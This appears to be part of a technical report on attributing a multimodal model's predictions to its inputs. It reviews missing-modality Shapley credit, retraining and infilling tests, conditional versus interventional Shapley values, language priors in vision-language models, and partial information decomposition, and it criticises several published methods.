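In medicine, parts of the input are often missing before anyone tries to explain the prediction. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied models that predict whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The models used six modalities: demographics, cognitive tests, MRI, PET scans for amyloid protein, spinal fluid tests and genotype. All 307 patients had complete data. Kamalov hid every combination of the last four modalities, dealt with the gaps in five different ways, and computed the share of credit that went to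 what the models had not received:

Phantom share = Σ|φ(hidden modalities)| / Σ|φ(all modalities)|

The phantom share averaged 12–23%, depending on how the model handled the gaps, and was 28–45% when all four modalities were missing. PET scans received the most phantom credit. A doctor could therefore read in an explanation that a scan had influenced the prediction when the patient had never had one.

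This happened even though the models predicted well. With data missing, they still ranked a patient who would develop dementia above one who would not about 88–90% of the time, compared with 91–92% for complete data. Filling each gap with the average value and adding a flag to mark it as missing gave the lowest phantom share. Multiple imputation, which estimates the missing values from the observed ones, gave the highest.

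Kamalov's results also clearly show that the phantom share depends on the reference value. When the model filled gaps with average values and the Shapley calculation used the same averages as its reference, the phantom share was exactly zero, because replacing a filled value with an identical reference value could not change the output. When the calculation instead used values from a sample of real patients, the phantom share was 17.8%.

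It's less clear how much of the phantom credit is a mistake. Kamalov points out that a missing test can itself be informative, since doctors and patients have reasons for skipping tests, and that the measure cannot separate credit for this information from credit for invented values. But the models in this experiment learned from patients with complete data, and any training with missing modalities dropped them at random, so the models are unlikely to have learned that a missing scan is informative about the patient.

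Kamalov then had language models turn the attributions into written reports for doctors. For the three open-weight models, the odds that a claim would cite a missing modality as evidence roughly doubled as the phantom share went from 0 to 100%. An increase of 10 percentage points would therefore raise the odds by only about 7%.

### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to deal with strange inputs. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), evaluates methods that rank pixels by importance. They replace the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, train new networks on the modified images, and measure their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

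They first compared accuracy with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features. They then applied ROAR to three large image datasets. Three common explanation methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than a random ranking, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

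Retraining largely fixes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and the new network can learn to ignore the fill colour. But as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the new network is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose a bird's beak and its wings each identify the species, and the original network used only the beak. A network trained on images without beaks will learn to use the wings, so its accuracy will stay high even though the explanation correctly identified the beak as the part the original network used.

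The new network can also learn from the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels provide extra cues. For example, if the mask follows the outline of a bird, the network can use the shape of the hole to recognize the bird.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR also favours masks of certain shapes. They removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using any explanation. The retrained network scored 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither mask contained any information about the model, but ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

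They then blurred the importance maps from real explanation methods, which makes the masks more like solid blocks. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score for ROAD, a variant with a different removal procedure, in 78 of 81. They also proved that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. In their example, the correct label depends only on the first of two pixels. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher gets a perfect score, whichever pixel the model used.

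### Training with gaps and dropping tokens

Another option is to include masked images in the original training. Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out at random. Masking then disrupted its predictions much less, and the test with four explanations now worked, because masking guided by the network's own explanation changed its predictions faster than masking guided by the other three.

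This is a good solution if the developer deploys the retrained network. If an existing model stays in use, the explanation describes the retrained network instead of the deployed one. Retraining also does not determine which reference value to use. Two of Kamalov's five strategies included random gaps in training and still had phantom shares of about 13%.

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patch tokens, so a researcher can drop the tokens for the unwanted patches and run the model on the rest, without choosing a fill colour. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it often kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. When its prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. Retraining the model with missing patches made little difference, so the original could be tested without retraining.

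Blocking attention to visual tokens is a similar approach for VLMs. It removes the content of the fill and much of the strangeness of a masked input without changing the model. In the comparison of six methods, it came closest to the text-only output, but the distance was still 0.37, so it is not quite the same as having no image. If a researcher removes only some of the tokens, the remaining ones may also contain some of what the researcher meant to remove, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches.

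### Refilling the gap with realistic pixels

Zhu and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and make the masked images more realistic. Their test, FUD, keeps the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and replaces the others with random noise. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then fills in the replaced pixels. After each denoising step, FUD restores the kept pixels to their original values. FUD records the classifier's confidence in the original class as it keeps fewer pixels. With a good explanation, that confidence should stay high for longer.

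Realistic filling has an obvious danger. If a researcher masks one banana in a bunch, the most realistic replacement is another banana. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier infilling methods can add evidence for the class in this way. Once the image x has become fairly realistic, FUD therefore moves it in the direction

∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term makes the image more realistic. The second uses the classifier's gradient to push the fill away from content that would increase the classifier's confidence in the original class y.

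Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They measured how well an automatic detector could distinguish the altered images from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 on images from the insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on images from FUD. FUD's images were therefore more realistic, though the detector could still often distinguish them from ordinary ones. Images from ROAD, a much older method, were nearly as realistic, with a score of 0.71.

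FUD also ranks explanation methods very differently from the insertion and deletion tests. Of the eleven methods compared, ISA came first on insertion but tenth on FUD, and BIG came first on FUD but ninth on deletion. Across all eleven, the published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.02 between FUD and insertion, and 0.23 between FUD and deletion. The insertion and deletion rankings are also nearly uncorrelated with each other (about −0.05), so the choice of test can largely determine which method looks best.

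Zhu and colleagues' evidence does not establish their claim that FUD evaluates explanations more reliably. They show that confidence falls more steadily under FUD, as one would hope if important pixels were disappearing gradually. They also show that FUD produces higher-quality images, but most of their quality measures compare an image with the original photograph. On those measures, a fill that perfectly restored the masked region would get the best possible score even though it removed no evidence. Showing that FUD ranks explanations correctly would require a model whose basis for its predictions is already known.

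Zhu and colleagues warn that the term that pushes against the original class could also have adversarial effects. If the kept pixels were unimportant, the fill could mislead the classifier. They avoid this by keeping only the pixels that an explanation ranks as important. But a bad explanation ranks unimportant pixels highly, so the problem could still occur with the explanation methods that are most important for FUD to identify.

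Realistic filling makes masked inputs less strange, and FUD includes some steps to control their content. The result still depends on a reference value, which now comes from the diffusion model and the settings that steer it. FUD is also slower, at about four seconds per image with the usual settings, and the tests so far cover only image classifiers.

### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

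A Shapley calculation can also avoid unrealistic inputs by changing how it treats the missing parts. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the missing parts without regard to the parts that are present, as most of the methods above do. *Conditional* values average over what the missing parts would probably be, given the parts that are present:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

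Here x_S stands for the parts that are present and X_rest for the missing ones. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions give the same result only when the features are independent. Features in multimodal data are rarely independent, since captions describe their images and doctors' notes describe the same patients as the scans.

Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows this with a model that copies one of two related features. The same situation could arise with the pneumonia model from the beginning of this report. Suppose the model reports pneumonia whenever the notes contain the word "cough" and ignores the X-ray completely. Half of all patients have "cough" in their notes, half have a shadow on the X-ray, and the two agree in 90% of cases. For a patient with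 both,

v(∅) = 0.5, v(notes) = 1, v(notes and X-ray) = 1

Both versions give these values. They differ on v(X-ray). The interventional value is 0.5, because the X-ray has no effect on the model. The conditional value is 0.9, because a patient with a shadow on the X-ray will probably have "cough" in the notes. The X-ray's Shapley value is therefore

Interventional: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional: ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

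The notes get the remaining 0.5 or 0.3. The conditional version gives 40% of the credit to an X-ray that the model never used.

Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all purposes, because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones test the model on combinations of features that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats this as a choice between the two aims in its title.

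Investigators sometimes want an explanation to credit a feature the model didn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses redlining, in which a lender's model might never receive an applicant's race but could rely on a postcode that stands in for it. Conditional values can reveal this indirect influence. Interventional values are better for determining whether a VLM used its image, although they bring back the problem of strange inputs.

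*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a compromise that computes interventional values using only realistic combinations of features. This helps when enough of those combinations exist. In the pneumonia example, the model's predictions for the 10% of patients whose notes and X-rays disagree could show that it relies on the notes. If the notes and X-rays always agreed, only testing an unrealistic input or examining the model's internals could show which one it used.

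## Why can a model keep its answer after losing an input it was using?

Even if a researcher could remove a banana from a photograph perfectly, leaving no stray colour or unusual artefacts, the model might still answer "yellow" from general knowledge. The model could therefore have used the original photograph to answer without needing it.

### Two games with the same Shapley values

Two simple cases show the problem in numbers. In both, the parts of the input are a photograph (I) and the noun (T) that completes the question "What color is the …?" The rest of the question always stays in place. The score v is 1 if the model reliably gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

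In the banana case, the photograph shows a banana and the noun is "banana". Either input is enough for the answer, so the two are redundant. In the cup case, the photograph shows a red cup, a blue plate and a green bowl, and the noun is "cup". The answer requires both inputs, because the noun specifies which object to describe and the photograph shows its colour. This is called synergy.

| | Banana (redundancy) | Cup (synergy) |
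|---|---|---|
| v(∅), neither part | 0 | 0 |
| v(I), photograph only | 1 | 0 |
| v(T), noun only | 1 | 0 |
| v(IT), both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing the noun | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The photograph's Shapley value is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 for the banana and ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5 for the cup. By this measure, the photograph contributed 50% to both answers, although removing it leaves the banana answer unchanged and makes the model lose the cup answer.

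The interaction distinguishes the two cases. Adding the noun lowers the photograph's contribution from 1 to 0 for the banana, and raises it from 0 to 1 for the cup. But averaging over a dataset can hide this difference too. If half the questions are like the banana and half like the cup, the average interaction is zero, just as it would be if the photograph and the noun each supplied a separate half of every answer.

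Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, explain why this happens. They study measures of inequality, but the same arithmetic applies here. They split the total into what only the image supplies, U(I), what only the text supplies, U(T), what either can supply, R, and what only the two together supply, S. When v(∅) = 0,

Loss from removing the image = U(I) + S

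Gain from the image alone = U(I) + R

φ(I) = U(I) + ½R + ½S

Interaction = S − R

The loss from removing the image does not include R, so removal cannot detect what the text also supplies, however well a researcher masks the image. Researchers also cannot work out the four unknown parts from three scores, v(I), v(T) and v(IT), without a further assumption.

### Need and use

Even a complete split into these four parts would not show which input the model used. Suppose model A reports the colour in the photograph and gives the object's usual colour only when there is no photograph. Model B gives the usual colour whenever it recognizes the noun, and otherwise reports the colour in the photograph. Given both inputs, A uses the photograph and B uses the noun, but both answer "yellow", as they do when given either input alone. Their four scores are identical, and so is every measure a researcher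 could compute from those scores.

Mueller draws a related distinction with an example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have shattered the bottle. Removing one rock at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because the bottle still shatters in both.

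One response is to give each cause partial credit. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives Suzy and Billy ½ each when both throw.

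By this measure, the photograph's responsibility is ½ for the banana and 1 for the cup, so responsibility distinguishes the two cases, unlike the Shapley value. But the four scores still aren't enough to distinguish model A from model B. That requires information about what happened between the input and the answer, just as judging the rock-throwing requires knowing whose rock hit the bottle.

Exact overdetermination may be rare inside neural networks. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models, where components that favour the same output usually add to each other's effects. If inputs combine in the same way, removing one may lower the model's confidence without changing its answer.

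### Questions that a model can answer without the image

A model can keep its answer after losing an image because of language priors, regularities that let it predict the answer from the question. When only part of the image is hidden, the rest can contain co-occurring cues, such as a baseball field that makes a glove likely.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, measured how often models can do without the image. They tested eight open VLMs, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. Each model answered the questions with the original image, with a caption in its place, with a white image, with random noise and with no image at all. They define a model's visual dependence as

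Visual dependence = (accuracy with image − accuracy without image) / accuracy with image

The table gives averages over the eight models for the six benchmarks on which accuracy with the image was above 10%.

| Benchmark | Task | With image | Without image | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region | 73.5% | 1.6% | 97.8% |
| CountBench | Count objects | 78.6% | 9.5% | 87.9% |
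| InfoVQA | Read infographics | 66.0% | 16.9% | 74.4% |
| SPARKLE-Basic | Compare distances between points | 56.5% | 20.9% | 63.0% |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about simple shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% | 57.0% |
| MMMU | Answer questions in academic subjects | 46.5% | 42.7% | 8.3% |

In about a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with a caption as with the image. A caption may supply the same facts that the model would otherwise get from the image, so an image can be replaceable without being irrelevant. In one example, a model shown the image correctly identified a partly hidden yellow object as a cube. When the image was replaced with a caption that described the object as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", the model answered "a cylinder".

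Fu and colleagues argue that a model's correct answers cannot be credited to visual reasoning if its accuracy does not rise when it receives the image. This is a sensible rule for interpreting benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Model A would have a visual dependence of zero on questions about ordinary bananas, even though it takes every answer from the photograph.

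Some of the MMMU results also show that the images affected the answers. The smallest InternVL3.5 model had an accuracy of 27.3% with the images and about 35% without them, a visual dependence of −28.9%. The images could not have lowered its accuracy if the model had ignored them, although irrelevant images might have lowered it just as much.

### Removing objects from photographs

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) began by randomly dropping 75% of the visual tokens on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a photograph contains a particular object. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3%. The researchers suggest that the visual tokens may be redundant, the questions may require only coarse visual information, or the models may rely on language priors.

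Their other experiments help separate these explanations. When they blacked out three quarters of each photograph (the top half and the bottom-left quarter), accuracy fell by 14–19 points across seven VLMs. Random dropping leaves some tokens from every part of the picture, but a large black area can hide whole objects. The image encoder also mixes information between patches before the tokens are dropped, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. Redundancy among the tokens therefore probably explains much of the original result. With an entirely black picture, accuracy fell to 50–57%, close to chance, so language priors alone were not enough to keep accuracy high.

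Overall accuracy also understates the damage. The answer to about half of the POPE questions is "no", and a model that can't see an object tends to say "no". In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", blacking out three quarters of the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 94% to 78%. But the supplement to *Seeing without Looking* shows that the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 61% for objects that were present and hardly changed for absent ones.

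Lan and colleagues then took photographs that did contain the object and altered only that object. The last column below shows the average difference in log-probability between "yes" and "no" ("yes" minus "no"), so zero means the two are equally likely.

| Change to the photograph | "Yes" answers, range across models | Average lead of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 4.56 |
| Object's pixels blacked out | 67–94% | 2.20 |
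| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% | 1.14 |
| Object replaced with an unrelated one | 27–63% | 1.05 |

The outline of a blacked-out object can reveal what it is, as with the bird-shaped mask described earlier. When a rectangle hid the outline, the models answered "yes" less often, but still much more often than for an entirely black picture, for which five of the seven never answered "yes". The surroundings therefore probably supported many of the remaining "yes" answers. The models were using the photograph, but they did not always need the part that showed the object.

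Removing an input can change a model's log-probabilities without changing its answer. A lead of 4.56 for "yes" corresponds to odds of about 96 to 1, and a lead of 2.20 to about 9 to 1. Blacking out the object's pixels reduced the lead in 86% of cases, so the model had not ignored them, although some of the change may have occurred because the black patch looked unusual.

### Changes inside the model

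In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in a model's hidden states when its answer stayed the same. They used multiple-choice questions about images from SEED-Bench. They shifted, cropped or rotated the images, or added text such as "Answer is B", always naming an option the model had not chosen.

Their results show that a model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while some of its answers change. Shifting the images sideways by up to 16 pixels lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B by only about 0.3 points but changed 6.2% of its answers. In one set of tests, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, so most of the changes cancelled out. On MMMU, the image could likewise have changed many answers despite the small overall difference.

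Wani and colleagues measured how far each alteration moved a model's final-layer hidden states, as a percentage of the average distance between the states for unrelated images. For Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting an image moved the states by 4% of that distance, and rotating it by 30 degrees moved them by 9%. Adding the text moved them by 78%, yet about 81% of the answers stayed the same. The same kind of text moved the states of Gemma-3-4B by only about 18%.

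The 78% is an average over all the answers, including the 19% that changed, but those probably don't explain it alone. Even if the hidden states for each changed answer had moved as far as those for an unrelated image, the states for the other answers would still have moved by about 72% on average. A more serious problem is that the model wrote the measured answers in its own words, and different wording can change the hidden states even when the meaning is the same. Wani and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring the state at the last token before the answer. There, the cosine similarity between the original and altered states was 0.92 with the added text and 0.995 with a shift (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The added text did change the model's internal state, but the 78% may overstate the change.

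These changes show that information about the image reached the position from which the model produces its answer but, like a successful probe, they do not show that the model used that information.

### Ignored, or used but replaceable?

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the answers a model gives to a type of question with and without images. They conclude that if the two sets of answers have much the same distribution, the model is by definition not grounding its reasoning in the images. Model A is a counterexample on banana questions. The comparison can also fail when the images are necessary. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia in 30% of cases both with and without X-rays, but only the diagnoses made with X-rays match the patients who have pneumonia. The overall distributions are identical even though the model uses the X-rays, so researchers need to compare the answers case by case.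 Asadi and colleagues also state that they are not claiming models never use images.

A better test is to give the model an image that contradicts what the text suggests. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer when asked the colour of the banana.

| Test | Uses only the noun when both are present | Uses the photograph, with the noun as a fallback | Combines the two |
|---|---|---|---|
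| Remove the photograph | "Yellow" | "Yellow" | "Yellow", probably with less confidence |
| Show a blue banana | "Yellow" | "Blue" | Either colour, probably with less confidence |

Removing the photograph tests whether the answer depends on having an image at all, while recolouring the banana tests whether it depends on what the image shows. The experiments with recoloured strawberries described earlier therefore favour the second or third kind of model, at least for questions about "this" object. A model can't detect that a strawberry is an unusual colour without processing the picture, so it presumably processes the colour of ordinary red strawberries too.

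Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Golovanevsky and colleagues decoded the hidden states of LLaVA-NeXT layer by layer as it answered questions about recoloured objects. When they asked about "this" object, the model favoured the colour in the picture by the middle layers and rarely switched. When they asked about "most" such objects, the usual colour often led at first, but the colour in the picture overtook it in the final layers. Lietzow and colleagues disabled 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads in five VLMs, which changed 68–96% of the answers that had given the usual colour but only 0.8–7.5% of those that had given the colour in the picture. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need additional processing to override it.

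Conflicting inputs are an imperfect test because a contradiction might change how a model processes its input. Results for colours also may not apply to X-rays, where researchers would need the patients mentioned earlier whose notes and X-rays disagree. Mueller advises adding possible causes as well as removing them. For example, a researcher could show the model a banana and ask for its colour without naming it. A correct answer would show that the photograph is sufficient, and the blue banana would show whether the photograph still matters when the question also names the object. To find out what happened in the original run, researchers would also need to trace the colour information inside the network, where removing one route can cause the model to use another.

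### When need is the right quantity

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model used the image. A hospital may want to know what its model will do if an X-ray fails to upload, and removing the image is the right test because it reproduces that failure. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models 200 questions about images that they had not provided. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro's common diagnoses for nonexistent medical images included heart attack and melanoma.

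Need is also the right quantity for checking whether a benchmark requires vision. Asadi and colleagues' proposed B-Clean procedure removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three frontier models, it left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks.

The scores on the remaining questions also help show whether a model used the images. A model that ignored them would repeat its earlier mistakes and score close to zero, apart from random variation in its answers. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on what was left of MMMU-Pro and 41.1% on what was left of MedXpertQA-MM, so the images changed many of its answers. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, it scored only 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But B-Clean also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, and it leaves a disproportionate share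 of questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. These scores are therefore poor estimates of how well the models understand images in general.

How much a model appears to need an input can also depend on the prompt. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt acknowledged that there was no image and asked for a guess than when the prompt omitted the image without comment. An auditor who used only the guessing prompt would have overestimated how much the questions required the images.

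Misleading images can still affect a model that has little need for images. In the SEED-Bench experiment, text naming a different option changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. A hospital that finds its model is just as accurate without X-rays can't assume that attaching another patient's X-ray would be harmless.

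## Can contribution be computed from the model's embeddings?

Removing an input produces a different run from the one a researcher wants to explain. Researchers can instead run the model on many ordinary examples and measure how closely its output tracks its internal vectors for the text and the image. Amit and colleagues do this with partial information decomposition (PID), partly in response to Sim and colleagues' call for internal measures of contribution.

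### Splitting information into four parts

PID starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If X reveals the result of a fair coin flip, it supplies one bit. Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target Y. PID splits this information into redundancy R, synergy S, and unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one source supplies:

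I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

There are four unknowns but only three known quantities. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, proposed a way to determine the fourth. They reasoned that X₁ has unique information if someone who sees only X₁ could make some decision better than someone who sees only X₂. Whether such a decision exists depends on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other.

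They therefore consider every distribution Q that keeps the true joint distribution of X₁ with Y and of X₂ with Y, but may pair the two sources differently. Over this set of distributions,

U₁ = min I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂)

U₂ = min I_Q(X₂; Y | X₁)

R = max [I_Q(X₁; Y) − I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂)]

S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y)

The first line is the information that X₁ adds once X₂ is known, under the pairing that minimizes this amount. The same Q solves all four problems.

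This is one of many definitions. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that the basic axioms of PID do not determine a unique measure, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the proposed measures. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suppose the target records two independent coin flips and each source reveals a different one. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, each source supplies one bit of unique information. An earlier measure, I_min, counts one bit as redundant, even though neither flip gives any information about the other.

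### XOR and AND

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y be their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one coin is 1. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. The two coins together determine Y, which has one bit of entropy, so S = 1 bit.

If Y is their AND, it is 1 only when both coins are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about Y is 0.811 bits. When X₁ is 0, Y must be 0, and when X₁ is 1, Y is as uncertain as a coin flip. Knowing X₁ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and I(X₁; Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. The same holds for X₂. To find the unique information, we can pair the coins differently:

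| X₁ | X₂ | Y | True probability | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Q keeps each coin's relation to Y, so X₁ = 0 and Y = 0 still occur together half the time, for example. But the two coins now always match, so someone who knows X₂ learns nothing more about Y from X₁, and vice versa. Both unique terms are zero, which leaves R = 0.311 and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5, the values that Bertschinger and colleagues give.

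Amit and colleagues use this definition but describe AND differently. They write that it has little redundancy and some unique information, because a 0 in either input forces the output to 0. But this is equally true of both inputs, so the definition counts the information as redundant. Bertschinger and colleagues prove the general rule that if two sources have the same joint distribution with the target, neither has unique information.

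### From embeddings to a percentage

Amit and colleagues' method has five steps and requires no training:

1. Run the model on a dataset and save three embeddings (vectors of internal values) for each example: one for the text, one for the image and one for the output.
2. Sort each kind of embedding into clusters with K-means, which groups vectors around a chosen number of centres. Each example is now just three labels, such as text cluster 4, image cluster 7 and output cluster 2.
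3. Count how often each text cluster occurs with each output cluster, and do the same for the image clusters.
4. Find the distribution Q that matches these counts and leaves the most uncertainty about the output. The algorithm alternates between two projections. One spreads the probability of each text–image pair evenly over the output clusters, and the other rescales the result to match the counts. It repeats this up to 50 times.
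5. Compute R, S and the two unique terms from Q, and report each modality's share of the unique information:

C_i = U_i / Σ U_j

The alternating projections are the main technical contribution. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) had already solved the same problem with general-purpose optimization software, using an estimator called CVX. In the worst case, the computation for each step in such software grows with the cube of the number of cells in the table, while the computation for each round of projections grows in proportion to the number of cells. With 20 clusters of each kind, the table has 8,000 cells.

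Amit and colleagues first tested the algorithm on AND, XOR and three simpler rules, and report that its values were consistent with theory. They then combined two independent inputs drawn from the same normal distribution. Adding or multiplying the inputs gave each a share of about 50%. Weighting the second input by 10 or 100 moved the score towards that input. They conclude that the score captures each input's true influence.

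### Zero divided by zero

The score uses only the unique terms. For XOR and AND, both terms are zero, so the score is 0/0 even though the output depends entirely on both inputs.

The same is true of the addition and multiplication tests. In each test, the two inputs have the same relation to the output, so by Bertschinger and colleagues' rule neither has unique information and the correct score is undefined. The reported 50% must come from sampling and clustering errors, and it looks right only because those errors were about the same size for both inputs.

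In the weighted tests, an exact calculation would jump from undefined to 100% as soon as the weights differed at all. If Y = X₁ + 1.01 × X₂, for example, shrinking X₂ slightly and adding noise would exactly reproduce X₁'s relation to Y, so X₁ has no unique information and X₂ scores 100%. A score that shifts gradually as the weights change is therefore again a product of estimation error.

A small estimation error can make Amit and colleagues' formula attribute all of the contribution to one source. Liang and colleagues built a dataset in which the label depended only on synergy, with a true value of 0.56 bits. CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy, 0.07 bits of redundancy, and unique information of 0 bits for the first source and 0.01 bits for the second. The formula would turn that 0.01 bits into a contribution of 100% for the second source.

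Real questions about images can have the same structure. Liang and colleagues estimated that image and question together carry 6.58 bits about the answers in VQA 2.0, of which 4.92 bits (75%) are synergy. High synergy is expected because the dataset's designers paired the same question with different images that have different answers. One modality had 0.87 bits of unique information and the other had none, so the formula would give that modality all the credit on the basis of 13% of the information. These figures describe the dataset rather than a model, but a model that answers such questions well must capture much of the same synergy.

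Liang and colleagues also compared PID values with the drop in performance when a modality is missing. Larger unique information usually went with a larger drop (a correlation of 0.8), but performance could also drop a lot when unique information was small. Among cases with at most 0.05 bits of unique information, the drop correlated with synergy at 0.73. This fits the earlier formula, in which the loss from removing a modality equals its unique information plus the synergy.

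### Results for four models

Amit and colleagues applied the score to BLIP, which joins the modalities through cross-attention, and to three models that concatenate image and text tokens. The table lists the text's share of the contribution, and the remainder is the image's share.

| Benchmark | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma2-3B | SmolVLM-500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 55.5% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
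| GQA | 54.6% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| COCO captions | 58.9% | 58.5% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| COCO captions with errors | 57.3% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| ScienceQA | 52.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| NLVR2 | 53.8% | 52.4% | 48.6% | 65.2% |

Amit and colleagues take the nearly even split on VQA and GQA as support for the method, because both datasets require the image and the text. But a dataset that requires both should have high synergy, which the score leaves out. All but two of the 24 scores lie between 52% and 61%, although the tasks are very different. Estimation errors of similar size in both unique terms would also pull the scores towards 50%, and the published table gives no margins of error.

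They also compared ways of combining the modalities. The image's share was 55.3% when cross-attention ran from image to text, 38.5% when it ran from text to image, 54.7% when it ran in both directions, and 45.6% with concatenation. They recommend concatenation and two-way attention as more balanced, but attention from image to text was almost as close to an even split. A balanced score may also be wrong, since a task may depend mostly on one modality.

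Some of the published examples also do not match the formula. For "Is the surfer that looks wet wearing a wetsuit?", the appendix lists a redundancy of 0.3696 and unique information of 0.6308 for the text and 0.5241 for the image. The formula would give the text a share of 55%, but the printed share is 36.9%, which is the redundancy divided by the sum of the redundancy and the text's unique information. The same calculation gives the printed share in two of the other four examples. The columns may be mislabeled, but if the code mixed up the terms, the main results do not measure unique information. It is also unclear how the method produces values for single questions, since mutual information is a property of a whole distribution.

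### Corrupting the inputs

Amit and colleagues also checked how the score responds to damaged inputs:

| Input | Text share | Image share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Noise added to the images | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Text replaced with dummy text | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Words of the text in random order | 61.2% | 38.8% |

Adding noise to the images raised the image's share, and jumbling the words raised the text's share. Amit and colleagues attribute the first result to the model adapting to the noise and the second to its sensitivity to disrupted language. They also write that dummy text increased reliance on text, but in their table it lowered the text share by 5.1 points. Since the score is a ratio, the image's share can rise even if its unique information falls, as long as the text's falls by a larger proportion. The table gives only the shares, not the underlying values in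 bits, so it doesn't show whether the image's unique information rose or fell.

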